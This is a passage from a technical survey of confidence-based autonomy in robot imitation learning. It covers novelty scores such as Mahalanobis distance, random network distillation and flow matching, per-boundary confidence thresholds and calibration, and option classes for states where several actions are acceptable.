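This measures distance relative to how much the training data vary in each direction, so a deviation counts for more in directions where the data vary little. This solves the scaling problem automatically. Seligmann and colleagues calculate this distance for each action in the planned sequence and take the largest value.

The drawback is that Mahalanobis distance reintroduces the ring problem. If the training features form a ring, their mean lies in the empty centre, where the distance is zero, so the least familiar point would get the lowest novelty score. Whether the features of real policies contain such holes is an empirical question.

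In tests on real robots by Seligmann and colleagues, how well the score predicted failure varied widely. The area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect detector, was 1.00 for one model on a kitchen task but 0.58 for another on a task with cups. Part of this gap may reflect how often each policy failed, because even random scores do better on this measure when failures are common. Some failures also involve erratic movements in familiar-looking scenes, so Seligmann and colleagues combine the score with a check on whether successive plans agree.

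### Random network distillation

Random network distillation, or RND, replaces distance with a prediction error. Burda and colleagues developed it to help agents that learn from rewards find new places to explore. It uses two neural networks. The first, the target, has random weights that never change, so it turns each state into an arbitrary but repeatable list of numbers. The second, the predictor, learns to reproduce the target's output on the training states. Its error should be small for states like those and larger elsewhere, where it has had no practice. The novelty score is the squared error:

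m(s) = ‖target(s) − predictor(s)‖²

The target's output is arbitrary and serves only to give the predictor something to learn that it can't get right everywhere without data. *Random Expert Distillation* (2019) interprets the method as a way of estimating which states and actions the teacher's data cover. Each query takes one pass through two networks, however many demonstrations there are. At the centre of a ring of training data, the error will probably be high because the predictor has never trained there, but this isn't guaranteed, since a predictor can extrapolate correctly by luck.

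Biré, Kobanda and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Active Imitation Learning with Random Network Distillation*, used RND as the gate in their method, RND-DAgger. The teacher takes over when RND's prediction error exceeds a multiple of its average on the training data. They tried multiples from one to four and chose two for all three tasks. The rule closely resembles CBA's and may have a similar weakness. If the predictor fits its training data too closely, the average error shrinks and the agent asks for help too often.

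Biré and colleagues compared RND-DAgger with Ensemble-DAgger on a racing game, a maze and a simulated running robot, using programs as teachers in the main experiments. Ensemble-DAgger calls on the teacher when several networks disagree or when their average action differs from the teacher's. On the racetrack, the two methods completed about the same share of laps (94.4% for RND-DAgger and 95.2% for Ensemble-DAgger), but RND-DAgger passed control to the teacher 368 times and Ensemble-DAgger 2,785 times. In the maze, RND-DAgger reached the goal in 71.7% of attempts and Ensemble-DAgger in 62.6%.

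The novelty score accounts for only part of this. RND-DAgger also keeps the teacher in control until the state has looked familiar for several steps in a row. When Biré and colleagues added this rule to Ensemble-DAgger, its success rate in the maze rose to 70.7%, almost the same as RND-DAgger's. Ensemble-DAgger still took 80 minutes of the teacher's time, compared with 27 for RND-DAgger, because it needs the teacher's action at every step for comparison.

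Network design also matters. With smaller networks, the running robot's score fell from 2,490 to 2,167, below behavioural cloning's 2,455, although the cloning results varied a lot between runs.

The agents in these experiments sensed positions, speeds and distances to obstacles, so the results don't resolve the objection about images. Biré and colleagues leave images to future work and warn of the "noisy-TV" problem. A television showing static in the background produces a new image at every moment, so the agent might never stop asking for help.

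*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras et al., 2025) applies RND to camera images. The policy's own image encoder, which is kept fixed, turns each image into features for the target and predictor. The predictor trains on successful runs of the policy. A small data set is enough because the encoder has already learned to process images. The system sums the scores over a short period, since a policy can often cope with one odd image but not a long series.

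Römer and colleagues argue that novelty alone causes false alarms, because a policy may generalise to situations it hasn't seen. Their system therefore raises an alarm only if the policy's actions are also highly uncertain. CBA instead asks for help if either condition holds. This rule is more cautious and collects more data, but it interrupts the teacher in new situations that the agent could have handled.

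### Density scores from flow matching

Xu and colleagues' own score, logpZO, is meant to measure how probable an observation is under the training data. It uses flow matching, a technique for training a network to transform samples from one distribution into samples from another. Here the network learns to turn observations into random noise:

1. Take a training observation O, made up of image features and the robot's own state, and a list of random numbers Z of the same length, drawn from a standard Gaussian distribution.
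2. Pick a random point on the straight line from O to Z, and train the network to predict the direction of the whole line, Z − O, from that point.
3. For a new observation, ask the network for the direction at the start of the line and take one full step. This gives an estimate of the noise, Ẑ = O + network(O).
4. Use the squared length ‖Ẑ‖² as the novelty score.

A familiar observation should land among typical noise values near zero, and an unfamiliar one further out, where the Gaussian distribution gives a low probability. Calculating the observation's probability directly would require a quantity that is hard to estimate in high dimensions.

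Taking only one step in the third stage makes this interpretation less exact. If the noise is drawn independently of the observation, as is usual, then Z averages zero for any given O, and the best prediction of Z − O at the start of the line is −O. A perfectly trained network would give Ẑ = 0 for every familiar observation, rather than a typical sample of noise. The score then measures how far the network's output is from −O, which makes logpZO a prediction error much like RND. It can still separate familiar from unfamiliar observations, but it isn't strictly a probability.

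Xu and colleagues compared how well nine scores distinguished failed runs from successful ones. They used four simulated tasks and two on real robots, folding a towel and cleaning up a spill. They also changed the conditions, for example by moving the camera 10 cm or supplying a towel of a new colour. The table shows how often each of three scores ranked in the top three for accuracy.

| Score | Simulation (16 comparisons) | Real robots (12 comparisons) |
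|---|---|---|
| logpZO | 11 | 9 |
| RND | 10 | 8 |
| PCA-kmeans | 3 | 7 |

The learned scores were clearly better in simulation, but distance to a cluster centre came close on the real robots, where there were far fewer runs to judge by. None of the methods was very reliable. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged, is 50% for guessing. Even picking the best score for each task after seeing the results gave an average balanced accuracy of only about 76% in simulation and 74% on the robots.

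Xu and colleagues found that the learned scores sometimes relied more on simple information, such as whether the gripper was open, than on the images. Such a score could miss an unfamiliar object in plain view. The scores also raised many false alarms in new conditions. One policy trained only with white and grey towels still cleaned up the spill in 76% of runs with a green one. With thresholds set under normal conditions, most of the scores flagged too many successful runs on the real robots, in some cases nearly all of them.

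Learned scores also need updating as the agent improves. In *Reward-DAgger*, Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık (2026) collected 50 new runs after every policy update to retrain logpZO and reset its threshold. They left logpZO out of their real-robot tests because calibration with only 20 runs was too unstable. CBA's original test needs no training and uses each new demonstration immediately, which is an advantage when the state is a short list of well-chosen features.

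## Classifier confidence and how its thresholds are set

The distance test can't detect ambiguous states because they are close to the data, so CBA relies on the confidence test to catch them. The confidence test uses a number that the classifier returns with its chosen action. Chernova and Veloso describe this number as the likelihood that the state belongs within a particular decision boundary. Its meaning varies a lot between classifiers.

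### What confidence measures

In the corridor and driving tasks, the policy was a Gaussian mixture model. Training fits one or more Gaussians, or bell-shaped curves, to the states in which the teacher chose each action. With a single feature, a Gaussian with centre μ and standard deviation σ has the density

p(s) = 1/(σ√(2π)) × exp(−(s − μ)²/(2σ²))

at state s. The agent finds the Gaussian with the highest density at its current state and proposes the action that this Gaussian represents. The density can serve as the confidence.

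A density isn't a probability and can be greater than 1. At the centre of the curve it is about 4 if σ is 0.1, but 0.04 if σ is 10. It also depends on the units. If a programmer converts four features from metres to centimetres, every density shrinks by a factor of 100⁴, or a hundred million, although the task is the same.

A support vector machine (SVM) separates two actions with a boundary placed as far as possible from the nearest demonstrations on either side. Its score, f, is zero on the boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. The size of the score is proportional to the distance from the boundary if the boundary is straight, but the relationship is only approximate if it is curved.

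Platt scaling turns the score into a probability with an S-shaped curve:

P = 1/(1 + exp(−(αf + β)))

A program chooses α and β so that the probabilities fit the known answers on held-out data as well as possible. With α = 2 and β = 0, for example, a state on the boundary gets a probability of 50%, a state with a score of 1 gets 88%, and a state with a score of 2 gets 98%.

A random forest is a collection of decision trees, each trained on a different random sample of the demonstrations. Its confidence is usually the share of trees that vote for the winning action, so 80 votes out of 100 give 0.8. These shares tend to be too far from 0 and 1. *Probability calibration*, a page in the documentation for the machine-learning library scikit-learn, explains that an average over trees can reach zero only if every tree predicts zero. Random variation between trees usually prevents this. For the same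 reason, an action that is almost certainly right may get only 90% of the votes.

A confidence of 0.8 could mean that most trees agree, that a state is slightly to one side of a boundary, or that it is near the centre of a narrow Gaussian. The three numbers also behave differently when the agent moves away from all its demonstrations:

| Classifier | Possible values | Far from the data |
|---|---|---|
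| Gaussian mixture (density) | 0 upwards, with no upper limit | Falls towards 0 |
| SVM with a straight boundary (score) | Any number | Can keep growing in size |
| Random forest (share of votes) | 0 to 1 | Settles at a constant value |

A Gaussian mixture's confidence gives some warning of unfamiliar states by itself. An SVM's confidence can be highest where it has no data, and Platt scaling doesn't change this, since it maps a very large score to a probability close to 1. An agent that uses an SVM therefore needs the distance test more than one that uses a Gaussian mixture.

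### One fixed threshold

The simplest gate compares every confidence score with one threshold chosen by hand. Chernova cites earlier systems that used 0.5 and 0.25, and tested a fixed threshold on a Sony AIBO, which acted on its own only if its state was within two standard deviations of the most likely Gaussian. The robot had to follow a set circuit through a small maze of corridors, using three distances from its infrared sensor. It could go forward, turn left, turn right or make a U-turn, and a circuit took at least 26 actions.

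The robot asked for 53 demonstrations over its first five circuits. It then stopped asking and completed ten more circuits correctly. Five circuits take at least 130 actions, so the teacher chose at most 41% of the robot's actions during training.

For comparison, Chernova trained an agent on the same task with Prioritized Sweeping, a reinforcement-learning method. The agent learned from rewards instead of a teacher, and the rewards were larger for places it hadn't visited recently, to encourage it to keep going round. Chernova also made the task easier by reducing each distance to "wall" or "no wall". The agent still took an average of 275 steps, or more than ten circuits, to learn the best policy.

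Comparing 53 with 275 exaggerates the difference, because 53 counts only the teacher's actions, while 275 counts all the agent's steps. Confident Execution took at least 130 actions in total, roughly half as many as Prioritized Sweeping. It also had a person to tell it the right answer, while Prioritized Sweeping had to discover which actions led to rewards. The result shows a fixed threshold can work on a simple task with three features and four actions.

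A threshold of two standard deviations is more portable than a density threshold because it doesn't depend on the features' units, but the share of samples within it depends on the number of features. With one feature, about 95% of a Gaussian's samples lie within two standard deviations of the centre. If the agent measures deviation over all features together, as with Mahalanobis distance, the share falls to 74% with three features and 5% with ten. A ten-feature agent with this threshold would ask for help in almost every state, including those typical of its training data.

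The corridor robot made at least 260 decisions in its last ten circuits without requesting a demonstration from the teacher. Either its readings were more tightly clustered than Gaussian samples would be, or the software measured the deviation differently.

### Where a fixed threshold fails

Chernova and Veloso illustrate three problems with small sets of points from two classes, each class standing for an action.

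In the first set, the classes are completely separate and the classifier gets every point right, but the threshold is too strict and marks 28% of the points as uncertain. An agent with this policy would keep asking questions it could already answer correctly. A lower threshold would remove these requests without causing any errors.

In the second set, the classes overlap in the middle, where the classifier can't reliably tell them apart. The threshold is too low, so the agent acts in the overlap when it should ask the teacher. A higher threshold would make it ask in these states, and the teacher's answers might help the classifier separate the classes, unless both actions are right.

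In the third set, one class is much more spread out than the other. The threshold suits the compact class but marks 42% of the points in the other as uncertain. To see how this happens with densities, suppose each class is a Gaussian with one feature, the standard deviations are 1 and 5, and the threshold is a density of 0.05. The narrow Gaussian stays above 0.05 within about two standard deviations of its centre, which covers 96% of its points. The wide one has a lower peak and stays above 0.05 within only about one standard deviation, which covers 67%. The agent would ask about 4% of the states in one class and a third of those in the other, even if it classified both equally well.

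A real policy can have all three problems at once, in different parts of the state space. Lowering the threshold fixes the first and third but makes the second worse. As Chernova and Veloso put it, the agent then requests too many demonstrations of things it already knows and too few of what it hasn't learned.

### A threshold for each boundary

Their solution is to calculate a separate threshold for each decision boundary. In a Gaussian mixture, a "boundary" in this sense is one of the Gaussians. With an SVM that separates two actions, each side of the dividing line has its own threshold. The calculation has four steps:

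1. Split the demonstrations into a training set and a test set, and train the classifier on the training set only.
2. Classify the test set, for which the teacher's actions are known.
3. For each boundary i, collect the test points that it classified wrongly. Call this set Mᵢ.
4. Set the boundary's threshold to the average confidence of those errors: τᵢ = (sum of the confidences in Mᵢ) / (number of points in Mᵢ).

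For each new state, the agent finds the boundary with the highest confidence and compares that confidence with the boundary's own threshold. The rest of the control loop stays the same. The agent can therefore request demonstrations more readily when merging left, where it has made mistakes, and still drive straight on an empty road without requesting one.

The method assumes that new classifications at a boundary are likely to be wrong if their confidence is no higher than that of past errors there. It also removes the need to choose thresholds by hand. During training for the driving task, the policy had between 9 and 41 Gaussians, too many for anyone to keep adjusting the thresholds manually. In that task, Confident Execution needed half as many demonstrations with separate thresholds as with the best single threshold.

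Suppose a boundary misclassifies three test points with confidences of 0.55, 0.62 and 0.72. The threshold is their average, 0.63, so the agent acts whenever this boundary's confidence is higher than that. It would therefore act on a later misclassification with a confidence of 0.70. It would also act on the known error at 0.72, because at least one error is always above the average unless all the errors have the same confidence. If the confidences of errors are spread evenly around their average, the agent will act on about half of future errors.

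Chernova and Veloso chose the average to limit the influence of a few noisy points. They suggest basing a more cautious threshold on the maximum or the standard deviation. A threshold at the maximum, 0.72 here, would have stopped the error at 0.70, but it can still let a later error through. If the next error comes from the same distribution as the first three, its confidence is equally likely to rank anywhere among the four, so it has a one in four chance of being the highest and passing.

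A stricter threshold leads to more requests. Suppose the same boundary also classified 97 test points correctly, 10 with confidences below 0.63 and 20 below 0.72.

| Threshold | Errors stopped | Correct actions stopped | Errors among the accepted actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average (0.63) | 2 of 3 | 10 of 97 | 1 in 88 |
| Maximum (0.72) | 3 of 3 | 20 of 97 | 0 in 77 |

Using the maximum prevents one more error but adds ten unnecessary requests. That might be worthwhile for a car but not for a robot sorting balls, and neither rule considers how serious an error is. Both rules also ignore the correct classifications when setting the threshold. Later methods use conformal prediction to set the threshold for a target error rate, or choose it to keep the number of requests within a limit.

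### Four classifiers on the same data

To show that the method doesn't depend on one type of classifier, Chernova and Veloso applied it to four, all with the same data set:

| Classifier | Correct | Misclassified | Left to the teacher | Thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixture | 98.6% | 0.4% | 1.0% | 0, 0, 0.012 |
| Random forest | 99.1% | 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.14, −0.355 |
| SVM, quadratic | 98.5% | 0.1% | 1.4% | 335.33, −68.77 |
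| SVM, radial basis function | 98.9% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.825, −0.268 |

The two SVMs differ in the shape of boundary they can draw. All four classifiers left very few points to the teacher and made very few errors on the rest. The differences between them may not be meaningful, since one error in a thousand points is already 0.1%. The data also look easy, because every classifier was right on at least 98.5% of all points, even though the gate had held some back. The test shows that the method can find sensible thresholds on very different scales, but it provides little evidence about harder problems.

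The thresholds confirm that the scales are unrelated. A value of 335.33 can't be a probability, so Chernova and Veloso evidently used the quadratic SVM's raw scores without Platt scaling. The negative thresholds suggest that the sign of a score indicates the action. If so, the agent takes one action by itself when the score is above 335.33, takes the other when it is below −68.77, and asks the teacher when it is in between. The random forest's thresholds can't be plain vote shares either, since one is negative.

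The Gaussian mixture has another weakness when classes overlap. Its confidence decreases outward from the centre of each Gaussian, with elliptical contours, so a threshold high enough to exclude the overlap also excludes states equally far out on the other side, where the classes don't overlap. Chernova and Veloso note that SVMs don't have this drawback, because their confidence depends on the distance from the decision boundary.

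### No errors found

Two of the Gaussian mixture's three thresholds are zero, the value a boundary gets if it misclassifies no test points. Chernova and Veloso take this to mean that the model can generalise freely. A Gaussian's density is positive everywhere, so a zero threshold effectively switches off the confidence test for that boundary.

This is reasonable if the boundary has classified a thousand test points correctly, but not if it has classified only ten. If its true error rate is p and the points are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in n points is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

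p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Test points, all correct | Highest compatible error rate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

After ten correct classifications, the boundary could still be wrong about a quarter of the time. A boundary with a 10% error rate has a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of classifying all ten points correctly, and the agent would then rely on it completely.

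The number of test points for each boundary matters, and it can be small even when the whole data set is fairly large. Suppose the agent holds out 100 of its 300 demonstrations. If they are divided equally, each of 9 Gaussians gets about 11 points, but each of 41 Gaussians gets only two or three. An uneven split could leave some Gaussians with none. Those Gaussians would have no errors, so a program that follows the rule literally would also give them a threshold of zero.

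The problem is worst at the beginning, when the agent may have too little data to have found a mistake. The first recalculation can then drop the threshold from infinity, the most cautious setting, to zero, the least cautious. A programmer could avoid this by keeping a boundary's threshold at infinity until the boundary has classified a minimum number of test points, such as 30.

Conversely, if a boundary's only misclassified test point has a confidence of 0.95, that one error raises the threshold from 0 to 0.95, and the agent must then ask for help in almost every state on that side. The error may come from the teacher pressing the wrong key rather than from the classifier. Averaging reduces the influence of one bad point only if the boundary has other misclassified points.

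The table also assumes that the test points are independent and resemble the states in which the agent will act. CBA's data don't fully meet either assumption. Continuous driving produces near-identical states, and a random split divides many of them between the training and test sets, which makes the classifier look more accurate than it is. Holding out whole stretches of driving would be a fairer test. Demonstrations that the agent requested have the opposite bias, because they come from states that the gate flagged as difficult, where the error rate may be higher than in ordinary states.

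With the confidence test switched off, the distance test still stops the agent in unfamiliar states, but it doesn't catch errors in states close to earlier demonstrations. Suppose the distance threshold is 3 and a state lies halfway between a demonstration of "left" and one of "forward", 0.5 away from each. The state passes the distance test, so if the classifier picks the wrong action, nothing stops the agent until the teacher notices and corrects it.

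The distance test is also loosest when there are few demonstrations. Ten demonstrations spread evenly over a range of 50 units are about 5.6 units apart, which gives a distance threshold of nearly 17. Every state in the range is within 2.8 units of a demonstration, so all of them pass. Early in training, one of the agent's tests may therefore accept every state and the other nearly every state.

### Overconfidence and calibration

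A neural network classifier usually turns its raw scores into numbers that add up to 1, and the highest serves as its confidence. This confidence is useful as a probability only if the network is well calibrated, so that, for example, about 80% of the decisions it makes with 80% confidence are right.

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error. Decisions are grouped by confidence, and the error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighted by group size. For example, suppose an agent makes 60 decisions with an average confidence of 95% and gets 85% of them right, and makes 40 with an average confidence of 70% and gets 70% right. The error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

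Researchers in the late 2010s found that neural networks were typically overconfident, but some newer ones are not. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three newer image classifiers with three older ones and found that, on familiar kinds of images, the newer ones were more accurate but underconfident. ConvNeXt, one of the newer networks, was right 86.2% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.094. An older Vision Transformer was right 81.8% of the time, with an error of 0.038.

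Temperature scaling corrects much of this by dividing all the raw scores by the same number, T, before the network turns them into probabilities. If three actions have raw scores of 4, 1 and 0, the first gets a confidence of 94% without scaling and 74% with T = 2. A T below 1 raises confidence. Choosing T on held-out images cut ConvNeXt's calibration error from 0.094 to 0.016.

These results don't carry over well to small, specialised data sets. When Hekler and colleagues retrained some of the networks on four sets of medical images, the less accurate networks were again worse calibrated. A robot's few hundred demonstrations are probably more like the smallest of these sets, which had 780 images, than the millions of photographs in the main tests.

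Poor calibration is a serious problem for a gate with a fixed threshold of 0.9, because an overconfident agent would ask for demonstrations too rarely and an underconfident one too often. CBA avoids much of this problem by calculating its thresholds from the classifier's confidence in its actual errors. If the classifier inflates all its confidences, the thresholds rise too.

A change of scale can still affect a threshold set by the average. Suppose an SVM's errors have raw scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 3.0. Their average is 1.23, so the gate would stop a new error with a score of 1.0. Platt scaling with α = 1 and β = 0 turns the three scores into 0.55, 0.62 and 0.95, which average 0.71. The new error's score becomes 0.73, so it passes. The maximum doesn't have this problem, since the highest score stays the highest on any scale that preserves the order.

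The order of the confidences matters more than their exact values. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, study classifiers that decline to answer when their confidence is below a threshold, as CBA's agent does when it asks for help. They compare each classifier's ranking of its answers with an ideal ranking, which puts every correct answer above every wrong one. If a classifier is right 90% of the time, the ideal ranking would let it answer 90% of the questions without error. If it answered 95%, its accuracy would be 90/95, or 94.7%.

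Real classifiers fall short of the ideal because some of their errors have higher confidence than some of their correct answers. Recalibration that keeps cases in the same order of confidence can't help, since any threshold on the new scale accepts the same cases as some threshold on the old one. Temperature scaling can change the order slightly when there are more than two classes. In Rabanser and Papernot's tests with three image classifiers, it improved calibration but hardly brought them closer to the ideal. Averaging the predictions of five separately trained networks helped most, because it can change how individual cases rank.

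CBA's separate thresholds help when confidences run higher at one boundary than at another, because each boundary can have a suitable cut-off. But no threshold can separate a boundary's errors from its correct decisions if both have the same range of confidences.

In *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Zollo and Zemel (2025) tested robot policies that choose a value for each of seven parts of a movement, such as turning the wrist or closing the gripper. Calibration error was up to twice as high for some parts as for others. Fitting a separate Platt curve for each part gave better calibration than one curve for the whole movement, in some cases reducing the error by almost 20%. The tasks were simulated and similar to those in the models' training data.

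Good calibration on familiar data doesn't guarantee that confidence will be reliable on unfamiliar data. Rabanser and Papernot found that as test images became less like the training images, confidence became a worse guide to which answers were right. Hekler and colleagues found that on heavily corrupted images, every recalibration method they tried left one of the newer networks worse calibrated than before. A CBA agent sets its thresholds using its own demonstrations, so it faces the same risk when its actions lead to states those demonstrations don't cover, and it would still need the distance test even if its classifier were recalibrated.

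Even well-calibrated confidence in an action is weak evidence that the whole task will succeed. Zollo and Zemel used a model's confidence in its next movement to predict success, and found it most reliable about halfway through a task. It became less reliable towards the end, because confidence in the next movement can be high even after a mistake that the model can't undo. In one trial, the robot knocked over the wine bottle it was supposed to put on a rack.

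## States in which several actions are right

CBA assumes that each state has one best action and that the teacher demonstrates it consistently. If so, enough demonstrations will raise the classifier's confidence above its threshold everywhere, and the agent can work alone. But a robot with an obstacle straight ahead can pass it on the left or the right, and people tend to choose arbitrarily between equally good actions. The agent then collects nearly identical states with different actions attached, so its confidence there stays low and, as Chernova points out, it would never stop asking for help when it returns to them.

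More demonstrations can lower the agent's confidence when several actions are right. Suppose the teacher goes left or right with equal probability, confidence is the share of nearby demonstrations that agree with the most common action, and the agent acts only if confidence exceeds 0.63. After five demonstrations, at least four must agree for the agent to act, which has a 37.5% chance of happening. After 100 demonstrations, the chance that enough agree is below 1%.

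Timing can also make more than one action right. If a robot can safely start to turn anywhere between 1 metre and half a metre from the obstacle, then walking on and turning are both right throughout that range.

### Causes that look the same

Suppose a robot has ten demonstrations from about the same spot in front of a post, five of "left" and five of "right". The teacher may not have minded which way the robot went. The teacher may also have been consistent, but the robot's noisy camera recorded positions on both sides of the post as the same spot. Or the teacher may have pressed the wrong key a few times. Chernova and Veloso add a fourth possibility, a mismatch between what the teacher and the robot can sense. For example, the teacher may have been steering around a puddle that the robot cannot detect.

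All four produce the same data, because a demonstration records what the teacher did but not why. The agent therefore can't tell from the labels alone whether it is free to choose between actions.

### Uncertainty that more data can remove

Statisticians call uncertainty epistemic if it comes from a lack of knowledge and aleatoric if it comes from randomness in the process itself. More information can reduce epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, compare a coin toss with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili might give each answer a 50% probability in both cases, but a dictionary would settle only the question about the word.

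A single confidence value hides this difference. One way to recover it is to take several models that all fit the demonstrations and compare their predictions. Let H be the entropy of a prediction, which is 1 bit for a 50–50 choice and 0 for certainty. Then

reducible uncertainty = H(average prediction) − average H(each prediction).

Disagreement among the models can be measured as the entropy of their average prediction minus the average entropy of their individual predictions. If every model gives "left" and "right" a probability of 50% each, the difference is 1 − 1 = 0 bits, and more demonstrations won't help. If half the models are certain of "left" and half are certain of "right", the average prediction is still 50–50, but the difference is 1 − 0 = 1 bit, and more demonstrations could show which models are wrong.

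This is harder to do in practice. *Active Imitation Learning from Multiple Non-Deterministic Teachers* (2020) reports a test in a small grid world with two teachers who preferred different routes. The estimate of reducible uncertainty fell during training, as it should, only when the program averaged about 50 samples per estimate. Separate neural networks can also settle on different sides of an obstacle, so their disagreement looks like ignorance. *Diff-DAgger* (Lee, Kang and Kuo, 2024) shows this with two routes around a circle, and uses diffusion policies, which can represent several good actions at once.

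Whether uncertainty can be reduced also depends on what the agent senses. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two classes that overlap when the data have one feature but separate completely when a second is added. A robot that could detect the puddle would no longer see contradictory labels, but it would need more demonstrations to learn from the extra feature.

The source of new data also matters. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a case in which no amount of data from the usual source reduces the uncertainty, but one observation from another source removes it. Suppose a robot learns in an empty corridor, where it can walk on either side, and then moves to a hospital where everyone keeps to the same side. More demonstrations in the empty corridor would never reveal which side, but one in the hospital would. CBA's distance test helps here if the robot's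 features make the hospital look unfamiliar.

A gate should therefore respond differently to each cause of low confidence:

| Cause | Effect of more demonstrations | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Too little data | Remove the uncertainty | Ask |
| Equally good actions | None | Pick one and stay with it |
| Sensor noise | Show which action is usually right | Take more readings, and ask if a mistake would be costly |
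| Information only the teacher has | None until the agent can sense it | Ask, and add a sensor |
| Teacher error | Outnumber the mistakes | Ask again |

### Option classes

Chernova considered two simple ways to teach a free choice. The teacher could have an extra action called "random", or could list every acceptable action in each demonstration. Both make the teacher's job harder, and neither deals with noise. Her solution lets the teacher go on choosing one action at a time. The software looks for conflicting demonstrations and turns them into an option class, which means "any of these actions". It does this every time the classifier is retrained:

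1. Train the classifier and collect the demonstrations that fall below the confidence threshold.
2. Take the average nearest-neighbour distance used in the distance test and multiply it by 1.5.
3. Link any two low-confidence demonstrations that are closer together than this. Points connected directly or through other points form a cluster.
4. If a cluster has more than three demonstrations and at least two different actions, give all its points a temporary label such as "left or right".
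5. Retrain the classifier with the temporary labels and use the result as the policy.
6. Restore the original labels, so that the next update starts afresh.

Suppose six low-confidence demonstrations are described only by how many centimetres the robot is to the right of the post's centre, with the teacher's action in brackets: −4 (left), −1 (right), 2 (left), 3 (right), 5 (right) and 20 (forward). If the average spacing in the full data set is 2.5 cm, the linking distance is 3.75 cm. The first five points are at most 3 cm from their neighbours, so they form a cluster and are relabelled "left or right". The point at 20 is too far away to join them and keeps its label. When the agent's state falls in the new class, it picks an action in proportion to the original labels in the cluster, going left 40% of the time and right 60%.

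Restoring the labels matters most early in training, when a few scattered demonstrations can look like a conflict. If later demonstrations separate the actions, the option class doesn't form again.

Chernova also changes what counts as an error. If the teacher demonstrates "left" and the classifier assigns the demonstration to "left or right", that doesn't count as a misclassification, so it doesn't raise the boundary's confidence threshold.

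A weakness of the linking step is that a long chain of close neighbours can connect states where different actions are acceptable. For example, "forward" may be acceptable a metre from the post but not right in front of it. If low-confidence points link the two places, "forward" becomes an option in both.

### The obstacle experiment

Chernova tested option classes with a QRIO robot, which had to walk around a coloured post. Its state was its two-dimensional position relative to the post, measured by its noisy vision system. It could move about 10 cm forward, left or right. The teacher recorded 50 complete trials, choosing at random wherever several actions were valid. Chernova then trained CBA with and without option classes on these recordings, 20 times each, with the trials in random order. She called a policy complete if its confidence was high enough in every state that the agent would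 never need to ask for a demonstration.

| | Without option classes | With option classes |
|---|---|---|
| Complete policies | 20% | 90% |
| Demonstrations, average | 100 | 67 |
| Requested by the agent | 96 | 56 |
| Corrections by the teacher | 4 | 11 |
| Demonstrations in the areas of free choice | 43 | 15 |

The areas of free choice account for 28 of the 33 demonstrations saved, which suggests that option classes removed the requests they were meant to remove. More recordings would probably have increased the saving, since most of the agents without option classes were still asking for demonstrations when the trials ran out. Corrections rose, perhaps because an agent that asks less often has more chances to make mistakes.

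The difference between 4 and 18 complete policies out of 20 is too large to be due to chance differences in ordering. But every run used the same 50 recordings of one simple task, so the result may not hold for other tasks.

Chernova shows three of the policies learned with option classes, each dividing the space differently. One has four option classes, another has three, and the third has only one, "forward or left", because the demonstrations in front of the post happened to be separable. All three policies got the real robot around the post.

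A robot also has to stick with its choice. Chernova notes that it will oscillate if it doesn't commit to a side once it has moved, but her algorithm picks a new action at every step within an option class. If the robot had to move three steps to either side to leave the area, choosing left or right with equal probability at each step would take it nine steps on average instead of three. The program could avoid this by remembering the last choice until the robot leaves the area.

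### When a random choice is dangerous

The algorithm assumes that every action in a conflict is acceptable. That was reasonable for a post on an open floor, where the worst result of a bad choice was probably a detour or a bump.

Suppose a teacher walks a robot towards a staircase in 20 cm steps and turns it once it is within 30 cm of the edge. If the distance sensor can be wrong by 10 cm either way, readings between 20 and 40 cm will have both "forward" and "turn" labels, and the software may create the class "forward or turn". At a reading of 22 cm, the edge may be only 12 cm away, and a random choice of "forward" would send the robot down the stairs. An agent without option classes would stop and ask a teacher who can see the staircase.

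Teacher errors can cause lasting harm too. If one label in a cluster of ten is wrong, the agent will choose the wrong action on 10% of its visits, and it has an 88% chance of doing so at least once in 20 visits. A policy that always followed the majority label would avoid this error. One correction lowers the chance of repeating the error only from 1 in 10 to 1 in 11, although enough correct demonstrations may eventually raise the classifier's confidence and remove the option class.

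The risk is greatest when the teacher knows something that the agent can't sense. *Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability* (2025) uses a classic problem with a tiger behind one of two doors. The agent can listen to find out where the tiger is, but the teacher already knows, so it never listens. An agent that imitates the teacher therefore learns to open a door at random. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) shows that imitating a better-informed teacher can lead to random choices in many states.

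An option class that labels the doors "left or right" would have the same effect. Endless requests are safer as long as the teacher is there to answer, but they don't make the agent more independent. *RAIL* (2026) notes that in DAgger, more queries to the same teacher don't resolve the information mismatch.

In *Knowledge- and ambiguity-aware robot learning from corrective and evaluative feedback*, Celemin and Kober (2023) argue that an agent should ask again when a teacher's answers conflict. Their agent measures its lack of knowledge by how much a group of networks disagree. A separate network predicts where the policy will fail to reproduce the teacher's answers, which tends to happen where those answers contradict each other. The agent alerts the teacher but doesn't stop, so a repeated request takes less time than in CBA.

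They tested this in four games with a simulated teacher that gave wrong answers 40% of the time. The agent received roughly the same total amount of feedback whether or not it asked for it. The table shows final scores (higher is better) for agents that learned only from corrections. In the last column, the teacher makes no mistakes when the agent asks about a conflict.

| Game | Asks only when it lacks knowledge | Also asks about conflicts | Also asks, and those answers are always right |
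|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 107.6 | 129.3 | 198.15 |
| Skiing | −9,539.7 | −8,609.3 | −8,324.7 |
| Pong | 4.8 | 12.45 | 13.85 |
| Enduro | 79.3 | 84.9 | 93.3 |

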